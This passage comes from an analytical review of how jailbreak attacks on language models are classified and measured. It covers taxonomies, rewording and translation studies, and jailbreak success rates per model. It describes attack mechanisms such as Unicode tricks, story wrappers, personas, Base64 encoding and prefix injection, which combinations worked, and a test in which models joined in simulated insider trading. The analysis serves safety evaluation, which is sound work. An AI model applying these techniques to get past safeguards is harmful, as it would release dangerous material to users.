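Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge and tested it by placing each collected attack on a leaf according to its main mechanism. If an attack fitted two leaves or none, or a leaf was becoming a catch-all, they first tried tightening a definition. If that failed, they split a branch, merged two or added a new one, and then reclassified the whole collection. For every branching point, they wrote an "axis sentence" stating the cue that decides which branch a prompt belongs on.

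When an attack was unlike anything in the collection, Maple and colleagues would describe what was new about it, look for other attacks that used the same technique, and try out a temporary branch in the tree. They would keep the branch only if it made the tree more informative. One of their hypothetical examples of such an attack is a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

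The process ended when a full round produced no changes. In the finished tree, no two nodes could describe the same mechanism, every leaf had to have at least one real example, and each attack in the collection had to fit exactly one leaf. Maple and colleagues also applied looser tests, such as whether the tree was small enough to use and whether practitioners could understand its distinctions.

Maple and colleagues assigned every attack to a single leaf, but this is weaker evidence for the tree than it seems. They had already excluded studies that gave too little detail for unambiguous placement, and they left prompts that combine mechanisms without a dominant one for later work. These exclusions were bound to make the remaining attacks easier to classify. A more informative test would give new prompts to people who did not help build the tree and measure how often they choose the same leaf.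 The taxonomy's own requirements imply that they should nearly always agree.

Each mechanism in the tree can take many forms, so there are far more possible attacks than a benchmark can run. Maple and colleagues therefore sort the mechanisms into three tiers. Tier 1 is a representative selection, chosen for breadth and for how well testers can implement the attacks. The benchmark reports results for this tier. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion.

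For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories, so at least four categories had only one attack. If an attack produced an invalid prompt, the testers replaced it with a prompt from a different attack in the same category. This assumes that attacks in a category are similar enough to substitute for one another. That may be fair for two ways of misspelling a word, but it is less obviously fair for a persona and an innocent pretext, which are both classed as role-play and template jailbreaks.

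### Placing three prompts in the tree

Imagine a labeller who knows that three prompts are single-message attacks and has to find a leaf for each.

In the first example, the attacker has inserted invisible characters into several words of a harmful request. The visible wording is unchanged, so this isn't a Perturbation. The attacker also hasn't argued with the model's rules or rearranged the request. The labeller therefore chooses Encoding Abuse, then the category for encoding and Unicode tricks, then the leaf for Unicode changes. A second labeller who inspected the characters should reach the same answer without knowing who wrote the prompt.

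The second prompt asks for a short story in which one character explains the harmful activity to another. The model is asked to write about a character, not to play one, and the harmful request sits inside an innocent-looking task. The prompt therefore fits under Composition and Ordering, then context framing, then the leaf for a harmful core in a harmless wrapper. If it had told the model to play the character, it would have gone under Overt Carriers as a persona. Labellers could reasonably disagree, though, about the many prompts that ask the model to narrate a story in a character's voice.

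The third prompt is a harmful request with a euphemism in place of its most alarming word. Because the substitution changes the wording but keeps the meaning, the prompt belongs to Perturbation. The labeller must then choose between plain and transfer perturbations. Under Maple and colleagues' definitions, a person makes a plain perturbation by hand for a particular prompt, while a transfer perturbation is meant for reuse and comes from automated rewriting or sustained probing. Either process could produce this euphemism, so the labeller can't choose between them without knowing where the prompt came from.

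This breaks a rule of the taxonomy. Maple and colleagues say that a prompt's classification should depend "solely on the observable properties of the prompt", but the division between plain and transfer perturbations depends on how and why someone made the edit. A reader can sometimes infer this from the text, since an automated search may produce a string of characters that no person would write, but usually can't when the edit is a fluent paraphrase.

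The same problem affects Composition and Ordering, which includes algorithms that search for an effective arrangement of a prompt. The prompt that a search finds could belong to any of the families. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text, so their scheme excludes search methods. They compared it with the MLCommons tree and found that the tree mixes construction with automated search. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) separates the two by giving every attack one label for how the attacker searched for the prompt and another for how the prompt packages the request.

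The flaw is limited, and MLCommons could fix it by recording each prompt's origin separately. Most of the other divisions depend on things a labeller can see in the text. Form is therefore a fairly good way to tell one kind of attack from another, provided somebody has already established that the prompts are attacks.

### What the tree does with a harmless prompt

The request about removing red wine from a tablecloth shows why it matters that only attacks belong in the tree. Suppose a labeller ignores this rule and looks for the leaf that best matches each changed version of the request.

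| Change to the tablecloth request | Closest place in the tree |
|---|---|
| Typo | Plain perturbations, character-level edits |
| Paraphrase | Plain perturbations, local rewording |
| New formatting | Wrappers and schemas, if labelled fields count as a structured format |
| Translation into French | None |
| Fictional frame | Context framing and deception |

Four of the five changes fit the classification, although none of them is made as an attack. The first two are also standard in robustness tests. The typos in CheckList and HELM would count as character-level edits, since the definition of that category doesn't distinguish an attacker's typo from a customer's.

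In mathematical terms, the taxonomy is a function

$$\ell : A \to L$$

where $A$ is the set of single-message attacks and $L$ is the set of seventeen leaves. Given an attack, the function returns its leaf. It has no value for a prompt outside $A$, and no leaf means "harmless". Someone has to decide what belongs in $A$ before the tree is any use, and the mechanisms in $L$ don't supply a rule for doing so.

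MLCommons makes that decision by intent. Maple and colleagues limit the tree to attacks that "intentionally misuse or exploit" a model, which leaves out accidental noise. In version 0.5, MLCommons also used intent to define baseline conditions, as those of a "naïve, non-adversarial user".

The taxonomy can be useful for choosing tests even if it doesn't distinguish attacks from innocent uses of the same techniques, as Maple and colleagues could fairly reply. But it doesn't help a reader determine whether a high failure rate for character-level edits is due to the attacker's choice of edits or whether almost any typo would have had the same effect.

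### Could form draw the outer boundary too?

Defining attacks by form alone works better for some families than for others, because innocent users make some of these changes far more often.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. If 20% of the attempts and 20% of the ordinary prompts contain a typo, then 200 attempts and 199,800 ordinary prompts have one. Attempts make up 0.1% of the prompts with typos, the same share as among all prompts, so finding a typo doesn't help the developer identify attempts. Now suppose that 300 attempts and 100 ordinary prompts contain a command to ignore the model's rules. Attempts make up 75% of these prompts. The numbers are invented, but such commands are surely rarer than typos in ordinary prompts.

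A definition by form could work for the direct override category, though it would misclassify some prompts that quote a jailbreak in order to ask about it. It would be harder to apply to wrappers and schemas, because programmers routinely put text in structured formats, and to role-play, because many people do it for fun. For typos and paraphrases, it would label an enormous number of innocent prompts as attacks.

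A finer description of the edits would help a little. Maple and colleagues note that character-level attacks break up sensitive words, while a careless typist's mistakes can fall anywhere. If two of the twenty words in a request are sensitive, and each typo is equally likely to land on any word, a typo has a 10% chance of hitting a sensitive one. The chance that five independent typos all do so is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, so a prompt with that pattern is probably deliberate. But one typo in a sensitive word is weak evidence, and the method would miss attackers who scatter their edits at random, as Vega and colleagues did.

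The leaf labels may be more useful for comparing attacks with accidents than for telling them apart. A tester could collect real users' typos, give them the same leaf label as the attackers' typos, and apply both sets to the same seed prompts. The two sets would roughly match in form. If the attackers' typos produced many more unsafe answers, a likely reason would be that the attackers had selected typos that work. If both sets produced about the same number, the model would have a problem with typos in general.

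## Definitions by effect: ordinary rewording that changes refusals

Under a definition by effect, a transformation is adversarial if a model refuses the seed prompt but answers the changed version, regardless of who made the change, why they made it or what kind of change it was. This definition includes a careless typo that leads the model to answer and excludes an elaborate role-play that the model still refuses.

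### Treating the same request alike

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, then explains it when two letters in the question are swapped. The user gets the same information whether the swap was deliberate or accidental, and the developer has the same fault to fix. The model's refusal depended partly on spelling, which has no bearing on how dangerous the answer is.

A tester can also measure a prompt's effect without knowing how the prompt was written or having a catalogue of known attacks, whereas applying a definition by purpose requires a record of the search that produced the prompt. If a plain paraphrase ends a refusal, the tester can find the weakness before anyone exploits it.

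Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, describe jailbreaking as a failure of "invariance", in which the harmful request stays the same but a change in how the prompt presents it makes the model less likely to refuse. They class sycophancy as the same kind of failure. A sycophantic model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option because the user has endorsed it, even though the user is not attacking the model.

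To state the condition, let $R(q)$ be the set of prompts that make the same request as the seed $q$, and let $u_M(p)$ be the probability that model $M$ gives an unsafe response to prompt $p$. The model is invariant if

$$u_M(q') = u_M(q) \quad \text{for every } q' \in R(q)$$

A transformation $T$ is then adversarial by effect, for that model and that seed, if $T(q)$ belongs to $R(q)$ and

$$u_M(T(q)) > u_M(q)$$

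A model that answers every harmful request is perfectly invariant but unsafe, so Han and colleagues start from models that already refuse the plain request. The invariance condition also covers only changes that keep the request the same, and deciding which changes do so is hard.

Han and colleagues turned the condition into a training method. They make two copies of a model and freeze one. The frozen copy sees the plain harmful request, while the other sees a jailbroken version and writes a response. For each token $y_t$ of that response, they compare how likely the two copies were to produce it:

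$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q') - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the copy in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Training reduces the difference, so the model learns to respond to the jailbreak as it would to the plain request. Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 new ones. The models resisted about 99% of the attacks, even when another model had been trained to attack each one.

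This formula does not refer to anyone's intentions, and the same procedure could use paraphrases or typos. But the jailbroken versions came from PAIR, an automated attack, so an attacker's purpose still determined which changes the models learned to ignore.

### How often ordinary rewording ends a refusal

The most careful test of ordinary rewording is *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and produced four other versions of each: a paraphrase made by machine-translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received identical wordings, with output randomness set as low as possible. A judge model from a company with no model in the test labelled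 the responses, and its labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 185.

No type of rewording consistently led to more unsafe answers than the original requests. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, one for each model and type of rewording. Only six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe answers less common. Indirect questions, for example, cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers from 18.9% to 6.8%. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the requests were in Chinese. The tests could have missed smaller effects.

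These averages hide a good deal of change in individual requests.

| Model | Unsafe as written | Unsafe in the worst single version | Unsafe in at least one of five versions | Safe as written, unsafe in another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
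| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

None of the rewordings made Gemini 2.5 Pro less safe on average across the whole set of requests. But 13% of the requests drew a safe response as originally worded and an unsafe one in at least one reworded version. Rewording made responses to some requests less safe and responses to others safer, and these effects largely cancelled out.

Five versions give a model five chances to fail, so some of these failures could have been luck. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models. The judge's verdict didn't change from safe to unsafe for any of the 370 requests, so the rewording caused the failures, at least for those two models. By contrast, much of the apparent effect of the random edits that Vega and colleagues tested came from having many responses to choose from.

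Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested many more versions of each request. Despite the title, the prompts were jailbreaks in the usual sense, since the user asked directly for harmful material such as malicious code. Heverin collected about 65 requests that each of two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had refused, and made 25 altered versions of each. The changes included giving the model a role and making the question hypothetical. Heverin then classified all 3,274 responses by hand.

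GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the changed prompts and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But 31.8% of the original requests to GPT-4.1, and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o, got at least a partial answer in one or more of their 25 versions. If every changed prompt had had the same independent chance of success, these figures would have been much higher. For GPT-4.1 the expected share is

$$1 - 0.947^{25} \approx 0.74$$

and for GPT-4o it is about 67%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, while most requests never got an answer however Heverin changed them. Zhou and colleagues found a similar concentration. If failures in their five versions had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but the actual range was 12% to 28%.

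The content of a request mattered more than the type of change Heverin made, which had only a weak statistical association with the outcome. GPT-4.1 at least partially answered 24% of the changed prompts asking for ransomware text, such as a ransom note, and 9.3% of those asking for code to record someone's keystrokes, but neither model ever supplied malware code.

Heverin's figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Some of the reworded prompts asked for a general or non-operational description, which a model might reasonably provide after refusing the full request. Heverin also confirmed that the models refused the original prompts, but doesn't report how often they would have answered those prompts in 25 unchanged attempts.

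### Refusals and unsafe answers can fall together

Anyone who defines a transformation by its effect has to specify which effect. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 58.6% of them, down from 71.4% in English. Its unsafe answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. The remaining responses, which were neither refusals nor useful harmful information, rose from about 14% to 34%.

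This translation reduced both refusals and harmful answers, so it was adversarial if the term means "reduces refusals" but not if it means "produces more harmful answers". The definition of $u_M$ above follows the second meaning, which is closer to the purpose of safeguards. A researcher who counts only refusals could call a change an attack when the model refused less because it was confused.

The escape rate also depends on how a study counts partial answers. Heverin counted a response as an escape if it declined the request but included relevant details that someone might misuse. Without these partial answers, GPT-4.1's rate falls from 5.3% to 3.6%.

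### Eleven ways to ask

Testing many versions of a prompt can also make rewording look more powerful than any single version is. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful prompts in eleven tones, including polite, curious, fearful, flattering and threatening. They tested the rewrites on sixteen models and reported increases in attack success of up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 7% for the original wording to 64.5% for GPT-4.1's rewrites.

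Averaged over the sixteen models, the success rate on HarmBench rose from about 10% with the original wording to 36% after rewording. The 36% appears to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked, since no single tone averaged above 13.8%. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate versions did better than the original wording. Threatening versions succeeded 2.8% of the time and passive-aggressive ones 2.3%.

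Panda and Rai describe tone as an "attack surface", although frightened or curious people do write to chatbots in those tones. A definition by effect would count some of these messages as adversarial despite their neutral purpose, because the models gave unsafe answers to fearful versions of some requests that they had handled safely in the original wording.

The proposed remedy is to have a second model rewrite every prompt in a neutral tone before the main model sees it, so no one has to tell a frightened user from an attacker pretending to be one. If the rewriting always turned different versions of a request into the same text, the main model would satisfy the invariance condition automatically. In practice, the average success rate on HarmBench fell from 36% to 11%, close to the rate for the original wording. Llama 3.2 3B's rate fell from 64.5% to 21%, still three times its 7% rate for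 the original wording.

Changing the tone of a prompt did not always have much effect. On prompts from another collection, Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of the originals and 9.6% of the versions rewritten by GPT-4.1, with eleven tones to choose from.

### Which wording counts as the original?

An effect is a change from a baseline, usually the seed prompt. But the seed is only the wording that a benchmark designer happened to write, and it may be the most dangerous one.

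The Aithos Foundation found such a case in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. The foundation took a published scenario that tests whether a model will take part in insider trading and wrote 200 other versions, some much shorter or longer than the original. It ran each version 100 times on several models.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version every time. Qwen 3 took part in the trade in about 31% of runs on the published prompt but almost never on the much shorter versions. LLaMA 3.3 took part in over 85% of runs on the published prompt and also almost never on the much shorter ones. LLaMA 2 took part more often as the prompts got longer, and the published wording had no special effect.

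Shortening the scenario in the published prompt made Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 respond more safely. If Aithos had started from a short version, the same results would show that adding detail was an effective attack. Which transformation is labelled adversarial therefore depends on the starting prompt, even when the models' behaviour is identical.

Aithos suspects that the published prompt entered the newer models' training data and created a blind spot. This is possible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length, which suggests that it was not reacting only to text it had seen before. Some older models also did worst on or near the published wording, although their training data predated it. The scenario's length, or the details missing from short versions, may explain much of the difference.

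In an older experiment with typos, researchers started with even less ordinary prompts, the jailbreaks that people shared online in 2023. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, for example, told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Early that year, the best jailbreaks got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 almost every time. On the model's November version, the best one worked 48% of the time and the average one 10%. That version also refused to do simple sums when the question came with a jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves.

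They then used CheckList, a robustness-testing tool, to add typos to the jailbreaks. Changing 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 52%, 78% and 86%, respectively. The typos probably made the jailbreaks harder to recognize. Because the prompts were already jailbreaks, the result is only weak evidence of how a typo would affect refusals of a plain harmful question.

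The plain questions succeeded more often than the average jailbreak. The November model answered 42% of them, partly because the set included subjects such as legal advice and political lobbying, on which it often complied. The average jailbreak with typos succeeded at most 39% of the time. On average, then, adding typos at most made up for the success lost by using a jailbreak.

### Is translation an attack?

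A Yorùbá speaker may ask a harmful question in Yorùbá, a West African language, because they normally write in it. Another person may ask the same question in English, get a refusal, and then use a translation program to put it into Yorùbá. Even if the two Yorùbá prompts are identical, only the second person has transformed a prompt.

Benchmark designers treat translation in incompatible ways. Timm and colleagues count "encoding and translation transforms" among their jailbreak techniques. MLCommons excluded multilingual attacks from the scope of version 0.7, and Zhou and colleagues treated translation as one of several ways to express the same request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for seven African languages, classifies a direct request in one of those languages as having no "adversarial modification".

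Akinode and colleagues contrast these direct requests with a separate test, in which an algorithm replaces characters in a prompt and keeps the changes that get harmful answers. This contrast resembles a definition by purpose. It makes sense for a benchmark of African languages, since people who speak them shouldn't count as attackers just because most safety research uses English. But they use "adversarial" inconsistently, because they also apply it to 343 requests written for the benchmark. The models receive these requests directly, although a filter had first removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

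Under a definition by effect, whether translation counts as adversarial depends on the model and the language. For part of TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues machine-translated 100 harmful English requests and had native speakers correct the translations. The rates of unsafe answers to the translated requests varied across models and languages.

| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
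| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 9% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

Across all models and harmful prompts, the average success rate was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in African languages. Some models gave harmful answers less often in African languages. Grok 4's rate, for example, fell from 23.1% to 9.0%.

Refusals fell much more consistently, from 78.1% to 62.7% on average. Most of the difference came from a rise in deflections, from 6.1% to 20.1%. Akinode and colleagues use this term for responses that neither refuse nor provide the harmful answer, often because the model has misunderstood the question. A model that deflects is harmless on that occasion, but it may become less safe as it gets better at the language. On a set of Amharic prompts with African settings, Grok 4.3 deflected far less often than Grok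 3 but gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time, up from 13.1%.

The small average increase in harmful answers is also hard to interpret because the judge was unreliable. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label a sample of responses. The judge agreed with the majority label on 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The judge's errors alone could produce a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

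### A label that changes with the model

Translation was a much more dependable attack in 2023. Zhou and colleagues cite work from that year in which requests in less widely used languages got past GPT-4 about 79% of the time. If "adversarial" is defined by effect, a translated prompt can stop being adversarial when a developer improves a model, even though the text and the sender's purpose stay the same.

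The main objection to definitions by effect is that the list of attacks would differ for every model, and nobody could draw it up before seeing the results. Two developers could each report how well their model resists "adversarial prompts" but mean different prompts.

Even a standard jailbreak technique can have opposite effects on closely related models. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven small open models, with some of the requests in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Two of the models had the same base but different later training. Encoding the requests raised the success rate from 23% to 85% on one of them and lowered it from 20% to 12% on the other.

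The rest of the prompt also mattered. On the first of these models, the encoded requests stopped working completely when Machado and colleagues removed an instruction about how to begin the answer. Removing a message that told the model to be cautious and harmless made no significant difference, with success rates of 85% and 84%. These experiments show that a transformation's effect depends on the model and the surrounding text. Because they switch whole instructions and attacks on or off, they don't show how models respond to ordinary rewording.

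Maple and colleagues found a similar result in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. Three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacked prompts than to the unmodified seeds, possibly because these systems detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever the request. As a group, the attacks would not be adversarial by effect on these three systems, even though each came from a collection of known jailbreak techniques.

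The label can also depend on how testers count successes. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), an attack's success rate is "not a fixed property of an attack". Across four attacks and five models, changing the threshold for counting a success moved the reported rate by up to 54 percentage points.

Chance can also create attacks that don't exist. Suppose a tester tries 20 rewordings that make no difference at all and calls one adversarial if its result would occur by luck only 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly labelling at least one is

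$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Zhou and colleagues corrected for this in their 20 comparisons, but such care seems uncommon. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that only about a tenth used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates in any depth.

### Reporting instability without an attacker

Someone who cares about effects can accept all this and stop using the word "adversarial". It is still useful to know that a model answers one version of a harmful request and refuses another. Zhou and colleagues call this instability, and they recommend that benchmarks test several wordings and report how much the results vary.

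If a tester writes $k$ versions of each of $n$ requests, a simple measure of instability is the share of requests that don't get the same treatment every time:

$$I_M = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : M \text{ refuses some, but not all, of the } k \text{ versions of request } i\,\}$$

On the five versions Zhou and colleagues used, this share was 15% to 18% for the two GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure treats all versions equally, so nobody has to decide which is the original. It would have given the same result for the insider-trading scenario whether Aithos had started from the short or the long version.

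"Instability" also describes what Zhou and colleagues observed more accurately, because rewording affected harmless requests too. They ran the same test on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts got an answer as written but a refusal in at least one reworded version. An attacker has no use for most of those refusals, so it would be odd to call the rewordings that caused them attacks.

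Instability can only rise as testers add more versions of a request, so a figure means little without the number and kinds of rewording used. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, testing a single version found on average 53% of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the five versions, and testing three found 85%. A model that complies with every harmful request also has an instability of zero, so the rate of unsafe answers has to be reported alongside it.

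For GPT-4o, such a report would list the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers as written (5.4%) and the share that did so in at least one of five wordings (12.4%). A developer could act on those figures without deciding whether any of the wordings was an attack. Measuring how the model performs against someone who keeps searching for a wording that works would need a separate test.

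## One category per attack, combinable parts, or severity

An attacker can give a chatbot a persona, set a harmful request in a story and encode its most alarming words, all in one prompt. Researchers disagree about how a catalogue of attacks should record such a prompt. MLCommons classifies it by the mechanism that matters most, whereas FAR.AI lists its parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has proposed rating a jailbreak's severity, which doesn't require naming its mechanism.

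### One mechanism per prompt

Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one leaf category, based on its dominant mechanism, so the categories' shares of a benchmark's attacks add up to 100%. In version 0.7, they also argue that overlapping categories reduce agreement between annotators and make comparisons between organisations less stable.

It is hard to decide which mechanism dominates. One could remove the persona, the story and the encoding one at a time and see which removal does most to restore the refusal, but that would classify the prompt by its effect on a particular model. MLCommons wants the classification to depend only on what a labeller can see in the text. It is also possible that no single mechanism dominates. For example, the encoded requests that Machado and colleagues sent to one model worked only when combined with an instruction about how to begin the answer.

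MLCommons can mostly avoid this problem in its own benchmark because it can choose to implement attacks with an obvious main mechanism. It leaves compound attacks for future work. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves in this way. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of prompt injections and found that they usually combined several techniques. Their classes also don't overlap, but one attack can belong to several of them. A catalogue can therefore keep its categories distinct without limiting each prompt to one.

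*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into three groups by the weakness in training that they exploit, and puts any attack that exploits more than one into a fourth category, "mixed attacks". This compromise gives each attack a single label, so the totals still add up. But the prompt with a persona, a story and encoded words would get the same label as every other kind of mixture, so a developer couldn't tell from the label which weaknesses to repair.

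### FAR.AI's 67 parts

Timm and colleagues assume that a jailbreak usually combines several techniques, which they call primitives. Their catalogue has 67 of these, in four roles.

| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request without carrying it, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority |
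| Transformation | 17 | Encodes or converts the content, for example into another alphabet or an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the model's first answer |

In the general sense, a transformation is any rule that turns one prompt into another, such as setting a request in a story. Timm and colleagues use the term much more narrowly and would call the story setting a core strategy.

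Each attack in their test has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. If every combination were possible, there would be

$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6 \times 10^{9}$$

of them. The factor $2^{21}$ arises because each augmentation is either present or absent, and the 18 and the 7 include the option of having none. Many of these combinations are invalid, but Timm and colleagues still count more than $10^8$ valid ones. They allow only one transformation at a time because models often can't parse a prompt that has been through several.

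Splitting attacks into parts lets a tester estimate what each part contributes. In a random sample of combinations the parts vary independently, so Timm and colleagues compare the success rates of attacks with and without a part $p$:

$$\text{lift}(p) = \text{ASR}_{\text{with } p} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without } p}$$

Some parts raised success rates across models and domains, while others raised them only in some cases. Several made almost no difference or lowered the rate. If a part's contribution varies this much, a prompt's dominant mechanism may also depend on the model that receives it.

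Lift is an average, though, so it can mislead when parts work only in combination. Suppose a persona alone never works and encoding alone never works, but prompts with both succeed 40% of the time. In a sample with equal numbers of prompts with neither, one, the other and both, each part has a lift of 20 percentage points, although neither works alone. Testers have to run the combinations to discover this, and Timm and colleagues recommend that developers do so.

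Combinations also complicate the distinction between adversarial and neutral changes. A persona and a translation, for example, each have innocent uses. If they get past a safeguard only when combined, "adversarial" describes the combination better than it describes either part.

### The test of July 2026

Timm and colleagues used their catalogue to test flagship models from four companies. They collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They applied their 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations to these requests.

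An attack passed the three screening stages for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on 54 of all 72. An attack that passed the last stage was called a "universal" jailbreak. The term is broader than its definition, which requires success on only 75% of the requests in one domain, on one model.

| Model | Week of testing (2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
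|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks did far better than the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. The expert relied on a small set of effective parts and left out many that random search included. But the same models were weak in the same domains under both methods, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Expertise seems to have helped mainly by making attacks more effective against weaknesses that a random search would also reveal.

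The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as one that worked "across every domain we tested". This overstates the result, because the technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and the jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in only one.

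Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries doesn't rule out that up to roughly 0.3% of all combinations work against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share $p$ of combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. With $10^8$ combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. The expert's 500 failures are better evidence that these models are robust, because the same attacks succeeded so often against the other two models.

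The judging probably made all the counts too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses. The evaluators missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack with true success rate $\alpha$ would have an expected measured rate of 75% when

$$0.764\,\alpha + 0.023\,(1-\alpha) = 0.75$$

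which gives $\alpha \approx 0.98$. In biology the evaluators missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. In practice the evaluators probably miss fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are clear. The expert's attacks did include ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the threshold was stricter than it looks.

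Maple and colleagues criticise the test's narrow choice of hazards, which leaves out subjects such as hate, self-harm and non-violent crime. Timm and colleagues anticipate this criticism, arguing that developers have worked hardest on weapons and hacking, so a model with weak safeguards there is likely to be weak elsewhere. That is a fair inference about Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a model with strong safeguards in those areas could still be weak elsewhere, because its developer could have neglected everything else.

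Some models in the table are no longer current. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has November 2026 results for newer models and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cannot be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks, because an average of 5.7% could come from a few very effective attacks or from many weak ones.

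### Several labels for one conversation

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the combinations that people chose themselves, whereas FAR.AI built its combinations for a test. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial prompts each, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers labelled every technique in each conversation.

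Most conversations received more than one label. Personas and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of all conversations, and attempts to give the model conflicting goals in 46%. The counts for all the families, plus two extra categories for plain requests and ready-made automated attacks, add up to 180% of the number of conversations. Some of this overlap arises because each conversation contains several prompts, which may use different techniques.

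The 185 successful conversations appear 330 times in the results, because each one counts towards every family used in it. A useless technique can therefore look effective if attackers often pair it with a good one. MLCommons's rule is meant to prevent this double counting.

Only a catalogue that allows several labels per attack can show whether combining techniques helps. Sorokoletova and colleagues name a "most effective" pair: prefix injection, which puts text before the request or specifies how the answer should begin, and objective juxtaposition, which gives the model a legitimate goal alongside the harmful one. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). Prefix injection overall succeeded 19 times, or 31.1% of the time, which implies 61 conversations. Without objective juxtaposition, it therefore succeeded in 13 of 41 (32%). Adding objective juxtaposition made no visible difference,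 although the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

### An audit of 932 papers

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) looked for kinds of attack that the public benchmarks leave out. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers and merged these into 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known attack had 29 different names.

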